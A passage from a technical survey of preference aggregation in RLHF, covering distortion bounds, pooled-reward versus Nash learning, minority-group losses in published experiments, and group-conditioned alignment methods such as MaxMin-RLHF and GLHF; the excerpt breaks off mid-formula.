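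The definition of learning here is lenient. A method learns the ranking if, for some ε > 0 and every population, it outputs the correct ranking with probability at least ε above chance once it has enough comparisons. The number of comparisons needed may depend on ε and on the average reward of each response, but not on how individual rewards vary around that average. Proposition 5.1 shows that no method can meet even this standard when there are at least two responses and two user types, and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward differences.

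The simplest of their three proofs starts with a population that values A above B by Δ on average. A second population keeps a fraction 1/γ of these users, for some large γ, multiplies their rewards by γ, and replaces everyone else with indifferent users. The average reward is unchanged, so the method must still succeed with the same number of comparisons. But as γ grows, almost every comparison comes from an indifferent user, and the dataset becomes practically a series of coin flips. The method must therefore choose A with probability at least ½ + ε when given coin flips. Starting from a population that prefers B on average, the same argument requires it to choose B with probability at least ½ + ε on the same data, which is impossible because the two probabilities would sum to more than 1.

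For example, if Δ is 1 and γ is 100, 1% of the users value A above B by 100, and A wins 50.5% of the comparisons. With unlimited data, a method would eventually detect the extra half a percentage point, so this proof needs the definition's limit on the number of comparisons. The proof that uses mirror-image populations doesn't need the limit, because their comparisons are identical at every sample size. Shirali and colleagues credit earlier versions of the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues for annotators who always choose the response they value more, and to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang for Bradley–Terry annotators.

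Comparisons can also leave the size of the average reward difference unclear, even when they show which response is ahead. If half of the annotators choose A 96.7% of the time and the other half choose it 36.7% of the time, A wins two comparisons in three and its average reward lead is 1.41. In a like-minded population with the same win rate, the lead is only 0.69. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy for the average reward gives A 80% of the time in the divided population and 67% of the time in the like-minded one.

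### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They give every annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume Bradley–Terry choices with the same choice sharpness b for everyone. The reward in earlier sections then corresponds to b times the utility. At b = 5, an annotator who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks her favourite 99.3% of the time.

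A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, assuming unlimited data and the worst-case population. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

If each annotator makes one comparison and there can be many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

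**(b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).**

| Choice sharpness b | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on distortion | 1.08 | 1.31 | 2.53 | 5.00 |

The formula measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. Its numerator is the curve's slope at zero, ¼, and its denominator is the curve's average slope between 0 and b, (σ(b) − ½)/b. If the curve were straight, averaging choice probabilities would be the same as averaging utilities, and the bound would be 1.

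Random errors in annotators' choices therefore help, because their frequency shows how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues note that under the older assumption that people always pick the response they value more, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for voting rules that randomize. With Bradley–Terry annotators, the bound depends only on b. Noisy choices also have a drawback, because the sampling error in Gölz and colleagues' guarantees grows as 1/b when b is small.

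If we assume, plausibly, that a user prefers the worst possible response to the best one 1% of the time, then b = 4.60 and the lower bound is 2.34.

### The populations behind the lower bound

The proof uses one special response and many others. A minority values the special response at 1 and each of the others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a small number ε. When b = 5 and ε = 0.1, the minority is 19.9% of the population.

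The minority picks the special response over an ordinary one 99.3% of the time, and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time. Together they pick it exactly half the time. Annotators are also indifferent between any two ordinary responses, so every pair in the dataset is tied.

The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and each ordinary response has 0.080. But nothing in the data shows which response is special. With 100 responses, every method gives at least one of them a probability of 1% or less, and that one could be the special response. The method would then achieve an average utility of at most 0.081, so its distortion would be at least 2.45. The ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of responses grows and ε shrinks. (The appendix of Gölz and colleagues' paper prints the same probability for both groups, but the calculation that follows uses the correct shares.)

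If each annotator makes two comparisons, a method could find the special response without group labels by looking at how often a response wins both. When an annotator's choices are independent given their utilities, an annotator who compares the special response with two ordinary ones picks it both times with probability 31%, while an ordinary response wins both times with probability 25%.

Common methods can't improve on the bound by collecting more comparisons from each annotator. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to any number of comparisons per annotator, for rules that choose a Condorcet loser with probability at most one over the number of responses. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other in a majority vote. To prove the result, they raise the majority's utility for the ordinary responses very slightly, so that the special response narrowly loses to each of them.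 Pooled-reward training and Nash learning both belong to this class, so the bound applies to both.

### How much worse pooled-reward training can be

Without a KL constraint, the shared policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at least (1 − o(1))·b, where o(1) vanishes as b grows. For large b, this is twice the general lower bound. At b = 5, their exact expression gives 3.48. The following population comes very close to this value.

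| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.0339 | 0.0247 | 0.00975 |

A and B tie when annotators compare them, although A's average utility is 1.37 times B's. B and C also tie, although B's average is 2.53 times C's. Suppose that the largest group values C at slightly more than 0.01, so that C narrowly beats B, and that nearly all the sampled responses are B. The Borda count then depends almost entirely on how each response does against B, so C comes first, although its average utility is lower than A's by a factor of 1.37 × 2.53, or 3.48.

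The fit scores A and C by how each does against the sampled responses, not against each other, and the curvature of the logistic function can distort both scores. If annotators compare independently drawn responses, the total error is at most the square of the general lower bound, or 6.42 at b = 5.

### How a KL constraint makes the distortion exponential

A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues impose a maximum KL divergence instead of a penalty, and prove that each penalized policy is also the best policy under some such limit. They then measure the trained policy's distortion against the best policy within the same limit. For pooled-reward training, distortion can grow at least exponentially in b, written e^(Ω(b)).

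The construction has a large majority that loves C and mildly likes A, and a tiny minority that loves B. These numbers work at b = 5.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of annotators | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

C is by far the best response and makes up almost all of the responses that developers sample for comparison. A beats C in 3.00% of their comparisons, and B beats C in 3.14%. Nearly every annotator prefers A to B, but this barely affects how often each beats C, because the logistic curve is almost flat so far from zero. The majority's mild preference for A raises A's win rate against C by only 1.1 percentage points, while the minority's strong preference for B raises B's by 1.2. The fitted reward is therefore about 0.044 higher for B than for A, although A would beat B in 71% of direct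 comparisons. Annotators hardly ever compare A and B directly, so those comparisons barely affect the fit.

This mistake would be harmless if the policy could give C. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B about half of the time each and C almost never. Moving all the probability to either A or B requires a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69. Moving much of it to C requires far more. If the KL divergence is limited to 1 and the reference policy gives C with probability δ, the trained policy can give C with probability at most 2/log(1/δ).

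As δ goes to zero, the choice is between A and B. Pooled training picks B, which gives an average utility of 0.025, while A would have given 0.195. The distortion is therefore at least 7.8. At b = 10, with a minority of 0.02% and the majority valuing A at 0.1, the ratio is 500, compared with a general lower bound of 5.0.

The example needs extreme conditions. C must be over 320 times as common as A or B among the sampled responses, because otherwise the direct comparisons between A and B would correct the ranking. Yet for the policy to give B 99% of the time, C's reference probability must be about 10⁻¹⁵⁷, with a matching KL weight of about 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds of giving B rather than A would be only 1.56, and the best policy with the same KL divergence would be 1.4 times as good. Gölz and colleagues note that the construction relies on the mismatch between the sampled responses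 and the reference. They leave open how bad pooled training can be if developers sample the compared responses from the reference itself.

### Pairs that developers do not draw independently

In the previous section, a fit to a chain of comparisons ranked A′ above A, although every group preferred A. For any b, Gölz and colleagues build a chain that makes the distortion arbitrarily large. It starts with a response that three equally common groups all value at ⅓. Each new response reduces the utility of the group that values the current one most to zero and raises the other two groups' utilities just enough to win a majority. These are the first four responses at b = 5.

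| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Wins against the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

If annotators compare almost only neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step while the average utility falls towards zero. Pooled training then picks the last response, which is the worst. Once the average utility is small, each step lowers it by an amount roughly proportional to its cube, so the distortion grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

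Real systems draw pairs in a correlated way. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between the answers of two language models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its ranking could have the same problem.

### Why Nash learning matches the general bound

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of their comparisons, without fitting a reward. Such a policy always exists. The comparison can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy within the KL limit, and the player whose response the annotators prefer wins. The game is symmetric, so a player with the best strategy wins at least half of the time against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win.

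One possible opponent is π*, the policy with the highest average utility within the limit. Nash learning doesn't identify π*, but its own policy, π_N, must win against π* at least half of the time.

A bound on choice probabilities turns this win rate into a guarantee about utility. Let L = ¼ be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(b) − ½)/b be its average slope between 0 and b. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

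σ(b·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ b·(L·u − ℓ·v).

If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent, so the left side is at most b·L·(u − v), which is no more than the right side because ℓ ≤ L. If u is less than v, the curve lies below the straight line from −b to 0, so the left side is at most b·ℓ·(u − v), which is also no more than the right side.

Now let u be an annotator's utility for a response from π_N and v her utility for a response from π*, and average over annotators and responses. The left side is at least zero, so

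average utility of π* ≤ (L/ℓ)·average utility of π_N.

The ratio L/ℓ equals the general lower bound. The proof for Nash learning uses the inequality once because it compares the learned policy directly with the best one, while the proof for pooled training uses it twice.

Nash learning also avoids the failure in the exponential example. The KL limit keeps both players away from C, so the outcome depends on A beating B 71% of the time. It doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, as long as they compared every pair often enough to estimate its win rate. The proof requires only that the set of allowed policies be closed and convex, so it also covers other ways of keeping a policy near the reference.

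Developers normally penalize a policy's distance from the reference rather than limit it. The guarantee then compares the trained policy only with policies that are at least as close to the reference. Under a very heavy penalty, this guarantee is weak because the trained policy stays so close to the reference that there are almost no other policies to compare it with.

### The same bound for a single group

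Distortion concerns the average over the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues define a version of it for a single group, which is the average utility the group would get from its own best lottery divided by the average utility it gets from the policy. They let the policy depend on a user's observable context, such as her settings or the system's memory of earlier conversations. This context also shows which groups she belongs to.

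Their Theorem 6 extends the general lower bound to groups. If each annotator makes one comparison, then for any specified group with a positive share of the population, no algorithm can guarantee a better factor than the one above for every possible population. The bound holds at every sample size, even if the algorithm chooses each pair based on earlier results.

The proof uses a population in which context is independent of utility. A policy may still give different answers to different members of the group, but averaging it over their contexts gives a single lottery with the same average utility, so the group faces the same problem as the whole population. For example, if a fifth of the students love one unknown answer and the rest slightly prefer any other, knowing which users are students doesn't help developers find that answer. Choosing which pairs to compare doesn't help either, because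 every pair is tied.

The bound arises because the group's members disagree. If they all had the same utilities, enough comparisons labelled with the group would reveal the group's best response. Brodkey and colleagues also give an algorithm, GLHF, that approaches this best possible factor for many overlapping groups at once.

### Distortion and the alignment gap

A policy can have a perfect distortion of 1 and still fail a minority completely. Suppose 80% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% the reverse. A policy that always gives A has an average utility of 0.8, the highest of any lottery, so its distortion is 1 even though the minority gets zero utility. Population-wide distortion compares one shared policy with another, so unlike the alignment gap, it leaves out the loss caused by conflicting preferences.

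Group distortion compares a policy with the group's own best lottery, and for the minority here it would be infinite. But a policy that responds to context can serve the group's members differently and do better than any single lottery, so group distortion can fall below 1. The alignment gap can't measure this benefit because it describes the group by one reward function. It also penalizes each policy for its KL divergence, while distortion compares policies within the same KL limit on utility alone.

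A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to both 0.199 and 0.080 would shrink their ratio from 2.5 to 1.1, whereas a constant cancels in the alignment gap. This is why Gölz and colleagues fix the range from 0 to 1. A large ratio can also come with a small loss. In the populations behind the general bound, the ratio is highest as ε goes to zero, when all the average utilities also go to zero. At b = 5, the absolute difference between the special response and the others is at most 0.21, and the ratio is only 2.04 where that difference is largest.

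The cost of missing labels can also be expressed as an alignment gap. Developers who know every group's reward can always bring the minority's gap to zero, but without labels that gap has a positive lower bound. In the mirror-image populations at the start of this section, the 20% minority wants B in one population and A in the other, each time by 6. Any method produces the same policy for both, on average over any randomness in training. The formula for the two-group floor therefore applies, with the two possible minorities in place of the two groups. In at least one of the populations, the minority's gap is at least

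β·log cosh(3/β),

which is 2.31 at β = 1 and 2.93 at β = 0.1. The same calculation for the average reward, which differs by only 0.79 between the two responses, gives a loss of at least 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 0.1. The missing labels therefore cost the minority far more than they cost the population on average.

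## Measured losses of minority groups

The losses discussed so far were calculated for groups whose rewards are known. Experiments on trained models mostly use simulated annotators, which lets researchers fix what each group wants and how many comparisons it supplies. In these experiments, pooled training tends to serve a minority worse as its share falls, although none measures the alignment gap. Studies of real people find that groups rate answers differently, but a brief search found no study that measured how much a group of real annotators loses under a shared policy compared with one trained for it alone.

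### Film reviews

Chakraborty and colleagues offer two experiments with language models as evidence for their theorem. In the first, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote film reviews, and programs simulated the annotators. The majority, which supplied 80% of the data, preferred whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier rated more positive, while the minority preferred the shorter one. The team fitted one reward to the combined data, trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the resulting reviews for sentiment and length.

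Training on a single reward made the reviews very positive but left them longer than the minority wanted. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues present the first result as evidence that a single reward can't align a model with both groups. The second result is evidence against this, because max-min training also produced a single policy, and some scalar reward would have produced the same one. The minority's loss was therefore not an unavoidable result of sharing one policy.

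The pooled reward might still favor brevity. If length and sentiment are unrelated, the shorter review wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, because the minority always picks it and the majority picks it half the time. This corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of that size would multiply the odds of a short review by 58, and the majority wouldn't mind. With a light penalty, the minority should therefore get most of what it wants. The long reviews may instead come from a heavy penalty, an inaccurate reward model, incomplete training or a link between length and sentiment in the data. It's hard to tell which because the paper doesn't report β.

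### Simulated users with opposite tastes

The second experiment uses a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and groups with directly conflicting preferences. GPT-4 simulates the annotators, using a one-sentence description of what each group likes.

| Pair | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Answers an elementary school student could easily understand | Answers only a PhD student in the field could understand |
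| P2 | Concise answers | Very informative answers |
| P3 | Friendly, funny answers | Unfriendly answers |

Each group has 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For P1, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of A users to B users and measured the pooled reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response a test user chose.

| Ratio of A to B | B's share of users | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall accuracy |
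|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 33% | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 14% | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 9% | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Every group accuracy is a multiple of 0.004, which is consistent with 250 test comparisons per group. The standard error would then be about 3 percentage points. The minority's accuracy falls by 21.6 points between 1:1 and 2:1, which is far too much to be sampling error, and by a further 6.8 points between 2:1 and 10:1, which could be sampling error.

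Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so one would expect it to drop sharply and then decline slowly as a group's share shrinks. As in the A/B example, the ranking flips once a group falls below half of the comparisons, and reducing its share further doesn't change the ranking. So the table can't test the theorem's prediction of how the loss depends on a group's share, or the quadratic rule that replaced it.

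Conflict may not explain the whole decline either. The overall accuracy is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the reward model is right for exactly one group on each pair they disagree about, so those pairs always contribute an accuracy of 50%. In that case, the fall in overall accuracy from 0.686 to 0.568 must come from the reward model getting worse at predicting preferences that the two groups share.

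### Win rates after training

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and compared their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. A win rate of 50% means the group likes the trained policy no more than the original model.

| Training | P1: A | P1: B | P2: A | P2: B | P3: A | P3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
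| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Averaged over the three pairs, group B's win rate falls from 52.9% at 1:1 to 45.4% at 10:1, while group A's stays between 55.0% and 56.3%. At 10:1, all three minorities do worse than they would with the original model. The minority in the A/B example also does worse than it would under the reference policy.

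The individual numbers are very uncertain. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as most of the differences in the table. Many of the entries aren't multiples of 2 points, so the evaluation must have repeated some prompts or left some out. The paper reports no standard errors. The win rate for P1's group B falls to 44%, rises to 48% and falls again. The best evidence for a real effect is that group B does worse at 2:1 than at 1:1 in all three pairs, and worse again at 10:1 than at 2:1 in two of them.

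The max-min policy has the highest win rate for group B in every pair. The paper describes the policy's two reward models as learned from evenly mixed users, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Max-min training adds an average of 4.3 points for group B and 1.4 for group A over that row. Comparing it with the 10:1 row mixes the effect of the method with the effect of more balanced data.

A win rate is also a poor measure of the alignment gap. On P1, the max-min policy's two win rates add up to 117.5%. If GPT-4 judged the same answers for both groups, at least 17.5% of the trained policy's answers must have won for both, even though one group wants simple answers and the other wants expert ones. Some of the improvement is therefore in general quality. The experiment includes no policy trained for group B alone, and it doesn't vary β or measure preference diversity. GPT-4 generated the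 training labels and also judged the results, so any error about what a group wants would affect both.

### Pooled rewards when data is plentiful

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, simulate pooled training on growing amounts of data. The simulation has 24 "parties" of annotators, divided into three equal clusters, and three prompts with nine possible responses each. Each cluster has a favourite response that the other two dislike, and one compromise response gives all three a moderate reward. Annotators compare a response that everyone dislikes with each of the other eight. Half of the parties in each cluster make twice as many comparisons as the rest.

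Zhong and colleagues score policies by the geometric mean of the parties' rewards, after adding 8.5 to every reward to keep it positive. One of their baselines pools all comparisons with equal weight, and the other gives every party equal weight, however many comparisons it makes. Both baselines score clearly below the best shared policy at every sample size tested, up to 3,000 comparisons from the smaller parties, with 100 repetitions at each size. A method that keeps the party labels gets closer to the best shared policy at every size.

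The size of the remaining loss can be calculated from the published rewards. With unlimited data, the compromise wins about 84% of its pooled comparisons and each favourite wins about 74%, so the pooled policy always gives the compromise. The best shared policy instead gives each cluster its favourite on a different one of the three prompts.

| Policy | Cluster 1's reward | Cluster 2's reward | Cluster 3's reward |
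|---|---|---|---|
| Best for that cluster alone | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Best shared policy | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Pooled policy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean is about 9.22 under the best shared policy and 9.17 under the pooled one, so the loss that doesn't go away is 0.06. Compared with what each cluster could get from its own policy, the average loss is 2.44 under the pooled policy and 2.39 under the best shared one. Nearly all of it comes from the conflict, and better fitting could recover only about 2%. (This simulation has no KL penalty, so these losses are plain differences in reward.)

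Weighting the parties equally makes little difference because the three clusters already supply equal numbers of comparisons. The simulation therefore has no minority, so it isn't a strong test of whether reweighting helps a minority group.

In a second simulation, two parties choose among three responses, and party 1 is the smaller group, supplying one-third of the comparisons. With equal weights, the first response would narrowly beat the second, with 51% of the vote, but pooling the comparisons makes the second response win. Zhong and colleagues report the loss as 0.021, the margin by which the second response loses to the first under equal weights. Party 1 loses much more. It values the first response at 1 and the second at 0.1, so it loses 0.9 of a possible 1.

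### Ratings from real people

Real annotators' rewards are unknown, which makes their losses harder to measure. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to measuring them by training separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

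The team then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, once for each group. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs.

| Groups whose models were compared | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |

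All three differences are statistically significant but small in absolute terms. Training on everybody's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083 relative to the models before fine-tuning. The choice of group therefore mattered about a seventh as much as the training itself for toxicity, and more than half as much for emotional awareness.

These numbers don't measure any group's loss. Women's ratings produced a less toxic model by the one standard that GPT-4o-mini applied to every model, but the study doesn't show how much women would prefer that model to one trained on men's ratings or on everyone's. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have had to ask members of each group to judge all the models.

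If two groups' own policies differ by 0.035 on a score between 0 and 1, any shared policy differs from at least one of them by 0.0175 or more. By Pinsker's inequality, at least one group must then lose at least 2β × 0.0175², or about 0.0006β. This lower bound is very small, but it reflects only one quality, and the groups may differ more in others. It is also only indicative, because the scores come from each model's most likely output rather than from random samples.

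The raw ratings differ more between groups than the trained models do. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But some of this gap may come from people using the scale differently, which would not affect a reward fitted to comparisons.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's ratings of one answer. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping every rating separate by 0.242. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, probably in large part because the dataset was smaller. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per answer, so the difference between them is better evidence that voting discards useful information. It doesn't show which group that information came from, or whether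 that group liked the resulting model better.

### Why real differences may look small

Demographic categories may be the wrong groups to compare. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports wide differences within each of five countries, based on a survey of 15,000 people who chose among answers that expressed, for example, traditional or secular values, or that stressed economic security or self-expression. If men disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with women, the difference between the two groups' models could be small even though many people in both groups lose a lot.

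Comparisons can also hide disagreement among annotators when the responses are too similar. Developers usually sample several answers from one or more language models, and these tend to resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and found that, in 60% to 80% of cases, four sampled answers included none that expressed traditional values, or none that stressed security. Annotators who want such an answer can't show that preference by choosing among those four.

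This affects PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, designed to capture diverse preferences. Zhang and colleagues kept its prompts and responses but had GPT-4o relabel the comparisons in favour of one value at a time. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat the original model little more than half of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. When they replaced the responses with sets of four that one model wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to roughly 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels, the experiment doesn't measure any real group's loss. It suggests, however, that a reward model trained on PRISM could show little difference between groups simply because the compared responses rarely differ on the relevant values.

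*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures how well several existing reward models match people's opinions in PRISM, and finds statistically significant differences between the models (p < 0.001). A poor match could come from the choice of annotators, the base model or the fit, so these results don't isolate the effect of pooling.

PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so researchers can't use it to compare two groups' choices on the same responses. The DICES dataset has several annotators per conversation but covers only safety. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is better suited to measuring preference diversity. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. If ten people were split evenly between two groups, the difference in how often the groups chose a given response would have a standard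 error of up to 0.32 on a single prompt, so any estimate would have to combine many prompts.

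## What group labels and group-conditioned policies recover

The lower bounds assume that developers train one policy for everybody, and some also assume that nobody knows which annotator made each comparison. Developers can drop either assumption. Group labels used only during training can remove the losses from fitting and from missing information. The loss from conflict disappears only if the policy also receives the user's group as input when it answers.

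### Separate rewards and one policy

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF algorithm doesn't need group labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, then refits each model to its own annotators' comparisons, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest regularized reward under the current policy and takes one PPO step on that group's reward. The steps have to be small because if the policy moved all the way to that group's optimum, another group would be worst off in the next round, and the policy would jump back and forth.

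In a test with 60 simulated users split between two opposite tastes, the algorithm sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. It can't work if each annotator makes only one comparison. In the A/B example, it would put everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other, so both groups would look unanimous and the split would be 73 to 27 instead of 80 to 20. If each annotator compared A and B five times, it would misplace only 1.4% of them.

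Learning a separate reward for each group removes the fitting loss but not the conflict between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning several rewards doesn't determine what a single model should do. In the A/B example, even developers who know both rewards can't get the larger of the two losses below 0.434 with a single model.

### Borrowing data from other groups

MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model to one group's comparisons alone, so a group with few comparisons gets a poor reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues address this with SharedRep-RLHF, which lets groups share part of the reward. The weights of group u's reward are θ_u = B·w_u. Each of the K columns of the matrix B represents a trait that people may value, such as brevity, and everyone's comparisons help to fit it. Only the K mixing weights in w_u are specific to the group. The method assumes that developers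 know each annotator's group.

Their Lemma 3.3 states that the error in every group's reward shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole dataset rather than of the group's own sample. This can't be true for every group. If a group supplies a single comparison, that comparison is the only evidence about its mixing weights, and data from other people can't correct them. The proof bounds each group's error on its own comparisons, but then treats the total as a bound on one group's error across the whole dataset. The method still has an advantage, because a small group's comparisons only have to determine K numbers instead of a weight for every feature.

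Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough for a nearly optimal max-min policy. This number is the larger of two amounts. The first, as in ordinary RLHF, grows as 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall that developers will accept. The second is the number needed to identify the worst-off group, which grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, so halving Δ multiplies it by about 16. Δ is the difference in entropy between the worst-off group's optimal policy and that of whichever other group is closest in entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability.

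This result depends on the false lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose optimal policy has the highest entropy. Suppose one group values A at 2 and B at 0, while another values A at 10 and B at 11. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the second group's optimal policy has the higher entropy (0.58 versus 0.37), but the first group is worst off under any policy.

The extra loss is also avoidable. If developers know every group's regularized reward to within ε for every policy, they also know the smallest one to within ε. The policy with the highest estimated smallest reward is then at most 2ε worse than the true optimum, even if they misidentify the worst-off group. That mistake is likely only when two groups' rewards are close, so it has little effect.

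The experiments use groups that partly agree. For film reviews, the majority wants brevity, while the minority's score gives positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. For school maths problems, both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. Beyond that, the majority wants short answers and the minority wants elaborate, Socratic reasoning. The table shows the minority's mean score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
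|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min with true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF closes between 34% and 44% of the distance to the policy trained on the true rewards. The maths results are harder to interpret. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead at 15% and 20%, and SharedRep-RLHF's score falls from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplies more data, although better estimation should raise it. The reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain these differences, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. Even the bottom row comes from a shared policy, so the minority may still lose something there because of the conflict.

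### Policies that depend on the group

If groups don't overlap and developers know each user's group, they can run ordinary RLHF on each group's comparisons separately. With enough data, every group's alignment gap goes to zero. In the earlier example from Brodkey and colleagues with two equally common groups, this raises the average utility from ½ to 1, so the distortion is ½.

Real groups overlap. A woman over 45 who works from home may belong to three groups, but she gets one answer. Developers could train a policy for every combination of groups, but K groups can form up to 2^K combinations, and many would have very little data. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It handles one prompt with a fixed list of m candidate responses and takes one comparison from each of T users.

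GLHF keeps a lottery over responses and a weight for each group. A user's current policy is the weighted average of her groups' lotteries. She compares two responses, and the algorithm gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one, correcting for the probability that it picked that pair. Each of her groups' lotteries then shifts towards the responses that score well, as far as the KL limit allows. A group's weight rises if its lottery scored better than the policy she was using. After T comparisons, GLHF gives users the average of the policies from all the rounds.

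The guarantee is about how often a group's members would prefer something else. Take the single lottery within the KL limit that does best against GLHF's policy among the members of group k. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every group at once, its win rate exceeds its loss rate by at most

8·√(RH/(T·p_k)) + 8·RH/(T·p_k),

where p_k is the group's share of the users. R is m − 1 if the algorithm draws one response of each pair from its current policy, and m(m − 1)/2 if it draws pairs uniformly. H depends on the KL limit and on δ, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The main term is of order 1/√(T·p_k), so a group a quarter the size of another has twice the error.

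The bound has large constants, though. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the better way of drawing pairs, a group with 14% of the users must supply about 190,000 comparisons before the bound falls to 0.1. A language model can give so many responses that the bound is uninformative until developers narrow them to a short list.

If users choose by the Bradley–Terry model, this bound also limits each group's distortion. As T grows, the limit approaches the groupwise lower bound.

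### Groups whose members agree

The worst case needs a group whose members want different things. Let W* be the average utility that a group gets from its best lottery, and let Res be how much more its members would get, on average, if each received her own favourite response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, GLHF gives the group an average utility of at least

W* − (κ − 1)·Res,

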